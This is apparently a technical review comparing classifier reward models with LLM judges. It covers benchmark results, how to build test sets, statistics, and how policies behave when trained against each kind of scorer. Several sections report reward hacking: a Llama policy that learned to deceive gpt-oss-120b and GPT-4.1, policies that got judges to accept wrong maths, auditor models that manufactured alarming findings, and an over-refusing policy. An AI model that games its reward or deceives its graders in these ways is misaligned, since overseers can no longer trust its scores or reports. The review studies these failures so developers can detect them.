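*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a scorer can find the one right answer among four. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. The six subjects are factuality, precise instructions ("Answer without the letter u"), maths, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. The ties section has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good scorer puts every correct colour above every wrong answer without strongly preferring one correct colour to another.

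### Classifiers against judges, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, classifiers led RewardBench. The best open model, an 8-billion-parameter classifier called ArmoRM, scored 89.0, and the best open judge, Llama 3 70B, scored 75.4. The two models scored almost the same on ordinary chat (96.9 and 97.6). The classifier's lead came from safety (92.2 against 69.2), maths and code (97.3 against 78.5), and the harder chat questions.

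A classifier also led RewardBench 2 in 2025. It belongs to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained on 26 million filtered pairs. The table compares it with three judges.

| Scorer | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B (classifier) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
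| LMUnit, Qwen 72B (judge) | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

Malik and colleagues also trained their own classifiers to see which training choices help. Qwen-based models with 7 billion parameters beat Llama-based models with 70 billion on maths, so the choice of starting model can matter more than its size. One public preference dataset helped most with safety and focus, another helped most with factuality, and combining the two gave the best average score. Training for a second epoch sometimes helped, contrary to the usual advice, and eight of their 18 best models were trained for two epochs.

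By September 2026 the strongest judges had gained a large lead on some benchmarks and none on others. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested the Qwen-based version of the Skywork classifier alongside current judges.

| Scorer | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 8B (classifier) | 94.0 | 71.1 | 70.6 | 79.0 |
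| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9 | 93.1 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3 | 87.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 92.8 | 74.3 | – | – |
| Qwen3 32B, no reasoning | 87.5 | 66.9 | – | – |

The tests used samples of RewardBench (1,500 pairs), RM-Bench (500 prompts) and RewardBench 2 (100 prompts). The RewardBench 2 sample is so small that the classifier's four-point lead there could easily be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain GPT-6's 22-point lead on JudgeBench.

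Judges that use little compute have not overtaken classifiers in the same way. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) limited two Qwen3 judges to 64 tokens per reply, too few for written reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 classifier beat the larger, 32-billion-parameter judge by 11 points on RewardBench (97.6 to 86.8), 14 on RewardBench 2, 20 on RM-Bench and 15 on JudgeBench.

### Why the lead changes with the benchmark

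Models do better on JudgeBench if they can work out the answer themselves. When Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o solve the questions, it got 54.6% right, compared with 56.6% as a judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% as a solver and 64.3% as a judge. The two scores were further apart within subjects, with judging easier than solving in maths and harder in coding. A classifier generates no text, so it cannot work through a calculation step by step. The classifiers of 2024 scored 59% to 64%, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini reached 73% and 81%, even though judges were scored under a stricter rule.

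Li, Miao and colleagues found the same pattern between two judges. JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities without writing any text, matched GPT-6 on chat quality and refusals but trailed it by 13 points on code, 14 on maths and 28 on logic puzzles. They distinguish verdicts that a judge can read directly from the text from those it has to derive. Most questions about tone, relevance or refusal are of the first kind, so a classifier may be enough for them.

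Style accounts for the worst classifier results. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on RM-Bench in 2024, scored 89.0% on easy pairs but 46.6% on hard ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. On hard maths pairs it scored 28.4%. Reinforcement learning with that scorer might well teach a policy to write long, well-formatted wrong answers. The chat model SOLAR, used as a reward model, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 57.5% on easy pairs and 69.4% on hard ones.

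Classifiers do not inherently have this weakness. The model that Nandakishore tested averaged 92.3% on RM-Bench, so it must have scored at least about 77% on the hard pairs. Better training data probably explains most of that improvement. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA found that stating a criterion also helps. But results vary within a family. The Qwen-based Skywork model, for example, scored 70.6%. GPT-6 is much steadier, with accuracy only 1.7 points lower on hard pairs than on pairs with matching styles.

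Classifiers have remained more accurate than general-purpose judges on safety. The likely reason, which has not been tested, is that safety labels reflect a particular policy about what a model should refuse. A classifier trained on similar labels learns a similar policy, while a judge with a general prompt has to infer it. If so, including the policy in the judge's prompt would probably improve its accuracy.

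Familiarity with the test material also inflates some scores. RewardBench's maths pairs come from PRM800K, which many developers use to train reward models, and Tan and colleagues suspect that this is why top models reach 97% on its reasoning questions. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that the preferred answer in these pairs often has its final result in a box, while the rejected one often has it after the heading "# Answer". A classifier could learn to favour the boxed format from GPT-4's preferences and pick the right answer without checking any maths. In *Think Twice* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter classifier scored 95.1 on RewardBench but 70.9 on RM-Bench, where a reasoning judge from *RM-R1* (2025) scored 83.9.

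Label errors also matter when scorers are near the top of the scale. JEV and GPT-6 tied at 92.5% on RewardBench. In a 400-pair subset, a team member then relabelled every item that either judge had got wrong according to the original labels, without seeing those labels or the judges' verdicts. With the new labels, GPT-6 led by three points. A difference of a point or two between scorers above 90% on RewardBench therefore means very little.

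### Whether accuracy predicts a good policy

Frick and colleagues tested this directly. They took nine reward models and used each to train its own copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

1. The starting model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Each reward model scored all the answers. The highest-scoring one became the preferred answer, and a randomly chosen rank supplied the rejected one.
3. The researchers trained a policy on each set of pairs with DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from preference pairs without scoring new answers during training.
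4. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the policies' answers without knowing which model had written them, and cast 12,190 votes.

The best policy was rated 1216 and the starting model 1178. On the Arena's scale, that gap means the policy would win about 55% of votes against the starting model. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the starting model, including the one trained with the largest scorer, which had 340 billion parameters.

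Accuracy on PPE's human votes best predicted these ratings, with a correlation of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them. A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. But with only nine reward models, the 95% interval for the 0.77 correlation is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also chose that measure from many candidates and tested no LLM judges, and DPO gives the policy less opportunity to exploit its scorer than reinforcement learning does.

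Evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared RM-Bench scores with the results of policies trained by PPO, an older method than GRPO, and found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07). The correlation for RewardBench was 0.21. In their summary, they call the RM-Bench correlation strong, which overstates a result based on four reward models.

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N answers and the scorer picks one, with no training. The models chose among 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. Their average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores, so the benchmark is a good guide to a scorer's performance in best-of-N selection.

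They then ran PPO with 17 reward models. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests. Reward models that suited the policy raised that average to about 60, even though their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. The benchmark was useful for identifying bad reward models but not for ranking decent ones.

Using a reward model built from a model closely related to the policy mattered more. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, and results dropped sharply when the reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. Both were trained from the same Llama 3.1 8B base model, so sharing a base model isn't enough. Some of these mismatched reward models had the highest benchmark scores. Results also fell when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a leading reward model to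 their own policy's starting checkpoint rather than download the leading model. Their experiment included only classifiers, so it is unknown whether LLM judges have the same problem.

Accuracy poorly predicts how well the trained policy will perform, partly because it counts every wrong ranking equally. Swapping two mediocre answers does little harm in training, but giving the top score to an answer that flatters the user can spoil the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes accuracy measures that weight mistakes by their likely effect on training. These usually correlate with the policy's performance better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak. *R-Align* (2026) reports that two judges with similar benchmark scores can train very different policies.

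### Building a test set from the policy's own answers

Public benchmarks can rule out poor candidates. To choose among the rest, a developer needs answers like those the scorer will see in training.

The answers used to test a scorer should come from the policy, with two sampled for each of 400 training prompts at the same settings as in training. If an earlier run left a late checkpoint, the test should also include some of its answers, since the judge in Yu's spacecraft experiment passed a test that contained too few of the cases that mattered. A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of GPT-4o's JudgeBench pairs correctly, but only 44.8% of the pairs that Tan and colleagues built from its own answers.

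**Labelling.** Two people independently choose the better answer, using the written criteria and without seeing the scorer's verdicts, and a third settles disagreements. The first two people's labels cost $400 at $0.50 each, or $4,000 if experts label at $5 each. A program can label maths or code, but somebody should check the answers it rejects. Tan and colleagues found that their checker had marked some correct answers wrong because of formatting, so they discarded every answer on which the checker and a language model disagreed.

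Label errors make the measured differences between scorers smaller than the true ones. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a perfect scorer gets 90%, a scorer with a true accuracy of 87.5% gets 80%, and a true gap of five points between two scorers shrinks to four.

The developer should run a pairwise judge on every pair in both orders. Suppose the judge is right both times on 290 of 400 pairs, wrong both times on 50, and changes its verdict on 60. Its average accuracy is (290 + 30) / 400 = 80%, but under JudgeBench's rule it would be 290 / 400 = 72.5%. The average is fairer for comparison with a classifier, and the developer should report the 15% of changed verdicts beside it. That share can be higher in practice. Nandakishore's 8-billion-parameter judge changed 21.9% of its decisions when the order changed, compared with 0.2% for the classifier.

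**Report the uncertainty.** The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

If a scorer judges 80% of 400 pairs correctly, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or two percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the true accuracy is probably between 76% and 84%.

To compare two scorers, such as a classifier before and after retraining, the developer can run both on the same pairs and count the pairs that only one gets right. If there are 60 such pairs among the 400, a split of 39 to 21 means an accuracy gap of 4.5 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. A split of 34 to 26, a gap of two points, could easily be due to chance.

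The last two columns below give the smallest real gap that the test has an 80% chance of detecting. They assume accuracies near 80%. The figures for the shared test set also assume that exactly one scorer is right on 15% of pairs.

| Pairs | Margin of error for one scorer | Detectable gap, same pairs | Detectable gap, different pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 11 points | 16 points |
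| 400 | ±3.9 points | 5.4 points | 7.9 points |
| 1,600 | ±2.0 points | 2.7 points | 4.0 points |
| 6,400 | ±1.0 point | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |

A test on 400 pairs will usually distinguish an 80% scorer from one at 86%, but not from one at 82%. Detecting the smaller difference would take nearly 3,000 pairs. Because accuracy only loosely predicts how good the trained policy will be, the money would be better spent on a short trial run with each scorer.

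These figures assume one pair per prompt. Four pairs from each of 100 prompts contain less information, because a scorer that misinterprets a prompt tends to get all four of its pairs wrong. If the correlation between such errors is 0.3, the margin grows from 3.9 to 5.4 points. Nandakishore accounts for this with a bootstrap, which resamples whole prompts with replacement 10,000 times and recalculates the accuracy each time. The middle 95% of the results is a simple version of the interval.

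A scorer that does well overall may still be poor at judging one category, such as refusals, and detecting this requires a large enough sample from that category. Splitting 400 pairs evenly among eight subjects leaves only 50 in each, and the margin of error of 11 points is too wide to show such a weakness. A developer who is mainly worried about refusals should collect 400 pairs on those alone.

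## What happens when a model is trained against each kind of scorer

Policies learn to exploit both kinds of scorer. With a frozen classifier, the training score keeps rising after the answers start getting worse. LLM judges that give an immediate verdict often fail in the same way. Judges that reason first did better in one large experiment and worse in another, but the better result involved deception. Only a few experiments compare a classifier with a judge under the same training recipe, and neither does better in all of them.

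### The score that keeps rising

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller classifiers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then froze each classifier, trained a policy against it, and tracked the policy's scores from both the classifier and the 6-billion-parameter model.

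The classifier's score kept rising, while the reference score rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The reference score, counted from 0 at the start, follows

R(d) = d × (α − β log d).

α sets how fast the policy improves early on, and β sets how soon the classifier's errors reverse that improvement. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β × d, and is back to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5, and at d = 12.2 the policy is no better than when it started. Lowering β to 0.3 moves the peak to d = 10.3 and raises the gain there to 3.1.

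Larger classifiers had a smaller β and almost the same α, so developers could train against them for longer and get a better policy. More comparisons helped too, but classifiers trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance, whatever their size. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at nearly the same distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a developer should let the policy move when the classifier was trained on a given number of comparisons.

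Random error alone would not make the answers worse. Suppose a classifier's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same spread. As training raises the score, true quality then rises by half as much on average. The decline in quality that Gao and colleagues observed therefore needs another explanation, such as errors that grow as the answers become less like the training data.

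A KL penalty did not help much. It stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not improve the answers at any given distance. This result may depend on the training settings used.

### Immediate verdicts and written reasoning

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) applied the same design to LLM judges. The team, from Meta and Yale, used the open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b as the reference to score about 164,000 answers on a scale of 0 to 9, then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on those scores.

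Some of these models became direct judges, which learned to write only the score. Others became reasoning judges, which learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. The reasoning judges then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward that fell with the square of the scoring error. This second stage mainly fixed their formatting, cutting the share of malformed verdicts from 5–10% to less than 1%.

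The researchers used GRPO to train the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B for up to 1,200 steps, with the judge's expected score as the reward. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b scored the three models' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

The policies hacked the direct judges at every size. Most reached the maximum training score of 9, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then collapsed. Larger direct judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, as larger classifiers had for Gao's group. None of the four KL penalty strengths tried with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy prevented the collapse.

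When policies were trained against reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster until the end of training. The researchers inspected 100 of the Llama policy's answers and found that it had learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b, consistently using the same strategy to earn high scores without doing what the user had asked. The prompt for gpt-oss-120b already warned about answers written to manipulate the score. The researchers reworded it several times to target this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

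The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment. When GPT-4.1 graded the creative-writing prompts of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. It ranked above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. The two Qwen policies scored lower than the Llama policy.

The table shows how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set, where 100 is perfect agreement, and how gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies then changed.

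| Judge used in training | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14B | 87.8 | rose, then collapsed |
| Direct, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then collapsed |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, about 982 tokens | 89.3 | kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | weaker than with 982 tokens |
| Reasoning, 8B, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | more severe hacking than with 200 tokens |
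| Reasoning, 4B, no imitation stage | 85.1 | hacking, as with direct judges |
| Reasoning, 8B, no imitation stage | 86.0 | hacking, as with direct judges |

Agreement with gpt-oss-120b on the fixed test set poorly predicted how well the trained policies would perform. The 14-billion-parameter direct judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but gpt-oss-120b scored the policies trained against the direct judge far lower. Rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt raised the direct judge's agreement further but did not stop the reward hacking.

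Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning and enough room to reason at length. But the results could also mean that a judge that imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may pick up its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the imitation can fool the original as well. The rising score would then reflect those shared weaknesses rather than better answers. Two smaller tests are consistent with this explanation. Training against an ordinary Qwen3-4B reasoning judge, which had not been trained on gpt-oss-120b's output, produced little improvement by gpt-oss-120b's standard. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that had imitated the reasoning, performance still declined, but more slowly than with a direct judge of the same size.

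Reasoning judges also took up half the hardware. Each run used four machines for the policy and four for the judge, each with eight A100 chips. A full run lasted 120 hours, so the judge accounted for 3,840 of the 7,680 chip-hours.

The experiment does not include a Bradley–Terry classifier, one of the two scorers that developers most often choose between. Its direct judges are language models fine-tuned on marks from 0 to 9 to write a score. A Bradley–Terry classifier might fail sooner, later or in another way. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same design with Bradley–Terry classifiers, but its policies learn only from classifiers.

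### An experiment that favoured immediate verdicts

Seven months later, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reported nearly the opposite result for creative writing. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories labelled by readers' votes. This reference judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled about 21,800 more pairs, which the researchers used to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Half of these judges answered immediately and half reasoned before answering.

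For each writing prompt, the policy wrote two stories and the judge compared them in both orders. The policy then learned from the pair with DPO, unless the two verdicts cancelled out. Unlike in ordinary DPO, the policy wrote new stories throughout training, so it could discover what the judge overrated.

The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test set at every size, but the immediate judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, with an average lead of 126 Elo points at the peak. Elo ratings are based on wins and losses, and a 126-point lead corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. By the end of training, policies trained with immediate judges had dropped an average of 60 points from their peak, and those trained with reasoning judges had dropped 130.

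The gap was widest, at 302 points, when an 8-billion-parameter policy trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the reasoning judge, that policy peaked at about step 130 of 460. Training a judge for longer could make it less useful. One reasoning judge produced a better policy when saved partway through its own training, at 79.2% accuracy, than a later version did at 82.3%.

How the judges learned to reason may explain part of the conflict with the Meta–Yale results. The reasoning judges here learned through reinforcement learning alone, without examples of reasoning to imitate, and the judges that Liu and colleagues trained that way were also hacked. The choice of reference may explain more. The reference judge in the writing study gives immediate verdicts and comes from the same model family as the judges it was used to train. So in both experiments, the policies with the best reference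 scores had trained against the judges most similar to the reference.

Raychev and colleagues checked this by having another model, Qwen3-235B, compare the best stories from the two kinds of run. It chose the immediate judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, no better than chance. The highly rated stories were also not very varied. In one run with an immediate judge, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line.

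In both studies, larger judges generally trained better policies, and accuracy on a fixed test set did not reliably identify the best judge for training. The writing study also casts further doubt on strong KL penalties. Of the five strengths tested with an immediate judge, the weakest led to the highest peak score from the reference judge.

### Checking the judge against correct answers

Answers to maths problems can be checked without a reference judge, which can be fooled. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two small policies on school maths problems against judges that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The judges were models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and no special training. The reward came from the probability they gave to "Yes" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

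The judge accepted more answers by the end of training in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded its acceptance rate. Average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 combinations, and it fell sharply in several.

| Judge for the 0.5B policy | Answers accepted, start → end | Answers correct, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
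| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool, but the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did much worse than the Qwen judge of the same size. The mistakes that judges accepted can be hard to spot. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted, every step was right until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

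To test whether the judges caused the policies' failure to improve, Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answers. The accuracy of the larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose by 5.4 points, so the training recipe could improve it, although the judges' rewards had not. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its earlier failure to improve may have nothing to do with the judges. However, its accuracy collapsed when it was trained with the weaker judges, which did not happen with rewards based on the correct answers.

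Judges without the answer key can still be useful if they are strong enough. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's calibration experiment, training a small policy against an ordinary 27-billion-parameter judge raised the policy's maths accuracy by 3.3 points.

### Classifiers and judges under the same recipe

In 2023, Lee and colleagues ran an early direct comparison on summarisation. Training against a small PaLM 2 judge produced a better policy than training against a classifier that had learned from the same model's labels. Human raters preferred the judge-trained policy to the starting policy 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the classifier-trained policy.

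The small model agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, yet both policies improved. A third policy learned from a classifier trained on the largest PaLM 2 model's labels, and raters preferred that policy to the starting policy 71% of the time. Using a small judge directly therefore seems to have worked about as well as training a classifier on a much larger judge's labels, though raters did not compare the resulting policies with each other. Lee's group attributes this result to both staleness and the information lost when a classifier learns from labels, but the experiment does not separate the two.

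*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares more scorers, and its results are less favourable to classifiers, but only on some tests. The study started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and sampled two answers to each prompt, using prompts from real chatbot conversations. Each scorer chose the better answer, and the policy was trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. Two scorers were classifiers, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM. The other two used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge, with either a general prompt or a checklist written for each user's request. For the checklist, the judge rated every item from 0 to 100, and small programs checked items such as required keywords.

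The first three benchmarks below test whether answers follow explicit requirements, such as a format or a word limit. The last two test general conversation, with scores corrected for style or length.

| Scorer | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork classifier | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
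| ArmoRM classifier | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge, general prompt | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge, checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The results in the first three columns support the paper's title. The checklist judge was the only scorer that improved the policy on every benchmark, but the Skywork classifier was clearly better for general conversation. With a general prompt, the same 72-billion-parameter judge did worse than ArmoRM on all five benchmarks, though only by 0.1 points on FollowBench. The checklist therefore seems to matter more than whether the scorer is a judge or a classifier.

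One example suggests why. A user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and the policy produced one correct translation and one string of garbled text in several languages. The judge gave both 100 points with the general prompt, but with the checklist it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled text 0. The Skywork classifier gave them 25.5 and 0.

The checklist judge was expensive because each item's score was the average of 25 ratings. Grading took 92 hours on eight H100 chips, and training the policy took about three hours. At $3 per chip-hour, grading cost about $2,200 and training about $72. Using five ratings per item cut the grading time to 40 hours and worked about as well on two of the benchmarks, but less consistently on FollowBench.

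This comparison provides little evidence about reward hacking, because the policy was trained on a fixed set of pairs, so training could not reinforce new answers that exploited the scorer's mistakes. In two experiments described earlier, new answers were scored throughout training. Ranking answers with a judge beat using a classifier in the *RRC* comparison, and the routing study found small gains from sending uncertain pairs to a judge. However, language models graded the results of both, and the Meta–Yale policy shows how misleading such grades can be. Lee's comparison is older and smaller, but it used human raters.

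### Do pairwise rewards hold up better?

A scorer that compares two answers may give a policy fewer ways to cheat than one that scores each answer separately. Anthropic's experiment with alignment auditors, which are language models that question another model to find hidden or unwanted behaviour, supports this. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor, mostly on target models with a hidden behaviour planted in their instructions.

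The researchers first tried two pointwise rewards. One gave higher scores for more concerning findings by the auditor, and the other was a yes-or-no reward on targets with a planted behaviour. The auditor hacked both, by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario, and this reward was more robust.

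In the best version, half of the training was on calibration, using harmless targets with nothing to find. Over three passes through the data, the auditor's quality score reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, while its score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, compared with 13.1 for Opus 4.6, although the reward did not target realism. Pairwise judging does not explain all of these results, because the researchers found that they needed the harmless targets to keep false alarms rare.

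A commercial-scale run supports the same conclusion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training with GRPO and a generative reward model that compared each answer with a fixed reference answer. Pointwise scores within each group of answers had covered only about a quarter of the available range. Rewards based on the judge's preference probabilities were near the maximum even when the differences were tiny. Written pairwise verdicts worked better than either. For each prompt, the developers kept the reference answer in the same position in every comparison, so any position bias affected the whole group equally and GRPO removed it.

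Pairwise judging is not a reliable defence by itself. Liu and colleagues also trained pairwise judges, and the policy hacked the direct judge even though that judge matched gpt-oss-120b's choices 90% of the time. Training with a pairwise reasoning judge again produced a policy that deceived its graders. It scored 86.2% on Arena-Hard-V2's hard prompts, compared with 39.1% for the policy trained with a pointwise reasoning judge. The extra comparisons made training take about six times as long.

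### Signs to watch during a run

The training score rises whether the policy improves or learns to exploit the scorer, so a developer needs a second measurement to detect reward hacking. It needs to come from a judge that neither supplied the rewards nor labelled the scorer's training data, preferably one from another model family. Every 50 steps, the policy can answer the same 400 held-out prompts, and this judge can compare the answers with the starting policy's. Judging each pair in both orders takes 19,200 verdicts over 1,200 steps, which would cost about $50 with DeepSeek-R1 or $400 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at September 2025 prices.

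With 400 prompts, the win rate has a margin of error of about five points. If the training score keeps rising while the win rate falls by more than that, or stays flat for several checks in a row, the developer should pause the run. The first version of Beam's training would have met this condition, because its rating on the developers' held-out comparisons peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. The final version's rating rose throughout.

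The developer can also use these checks to choose which checkpoint to keep. The final one is often not the best, as the losses of 60 and 130 Elo points in the writing study show. But the best of 24 noisy results is probably partly due to luck, so the developer should test the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts.

A second judge may share the first one's weaknesses. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) reports that its policies, trained with a Qwen2.5 judge, beat every baseline when a Qwen3 model graded them. This result makes overfitting to one judge less likely, but a grader from another company would provide stronger evidence. Including a few hundred problems with known answers provides another check, even if the policy is being trained on a different task. If the judge accepts more and more solutions to these problems while accuracy stays flat, the policy is exploiting the judge's errors, regardless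 of how other judges score it.

Answer length is easy to plot and often the first thing to change. The policies that Lee's group trained through classifiers wrote longer summaries than the starting policy, though they still won after a correction for length. Beam's developers subtracted a penalty proportional to length from the reward because their reward model gave longer answers higher scores. A developer can also check whether the longest answer in each group usually gets the highest reward. But a run can go wrong while length stays steady. In one of Wang's maths runs, the wrong answers that the judge accepted averaged 186 tokens and the others 183.

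The developer needs to measure the refusal rate separately on fixed sets of harmless and unsafe requests, because a single overall rate can hide opposite changes in the two. A rise from 6 refusals to 24 on 300 harmless requests is too large to attribute to chance. A check like this would have caught the over-refusing policy that Mu and colleagues discovered only after training.

People still have to read sample answers, because the Meta–Yale policy fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. If a trick appears in 5% of answers, reading 60 random ones gives a 95% chance of seeing it. If it appears in 1%, the same chance requires reading about 300. The highest-scoring answers deserve extra attention. So does any sudden jump in the score, even when an independent judge confirms it, because the deceptive Llama policy's score rose fastest late in the run, when it looked most successful.

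Software can help readers decide where to look. A short script that counts repeated opening lines would have flagged the stories that nearly all began the same way. For larger runs, Rosu and Wang had a small model summarise the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts and then grouped similar summaries. The auditors trained on pointwise rewards stood out for questioning the target aggressively and manipulatively and trying to pressure it into confessing.

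Human ratings can also show whether the independent judge is still trustworthy. Beam's held-out comparisons predicted that it would beat another model, GLM 5.2, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time. A large gap would have given the developers reason to doubt their automatic ratings.

Once developers confirm that the policy is exploiting the scorer, they should return the run to a checkpoint from before the problem. A classifier then needs fresh labels that cover the new behaviour, while a judge may need only a new criterion. In early tests of the checklist method, for example, policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers then added an item to every checklist, with the maximum weight, for whether the response directly addressed the request.
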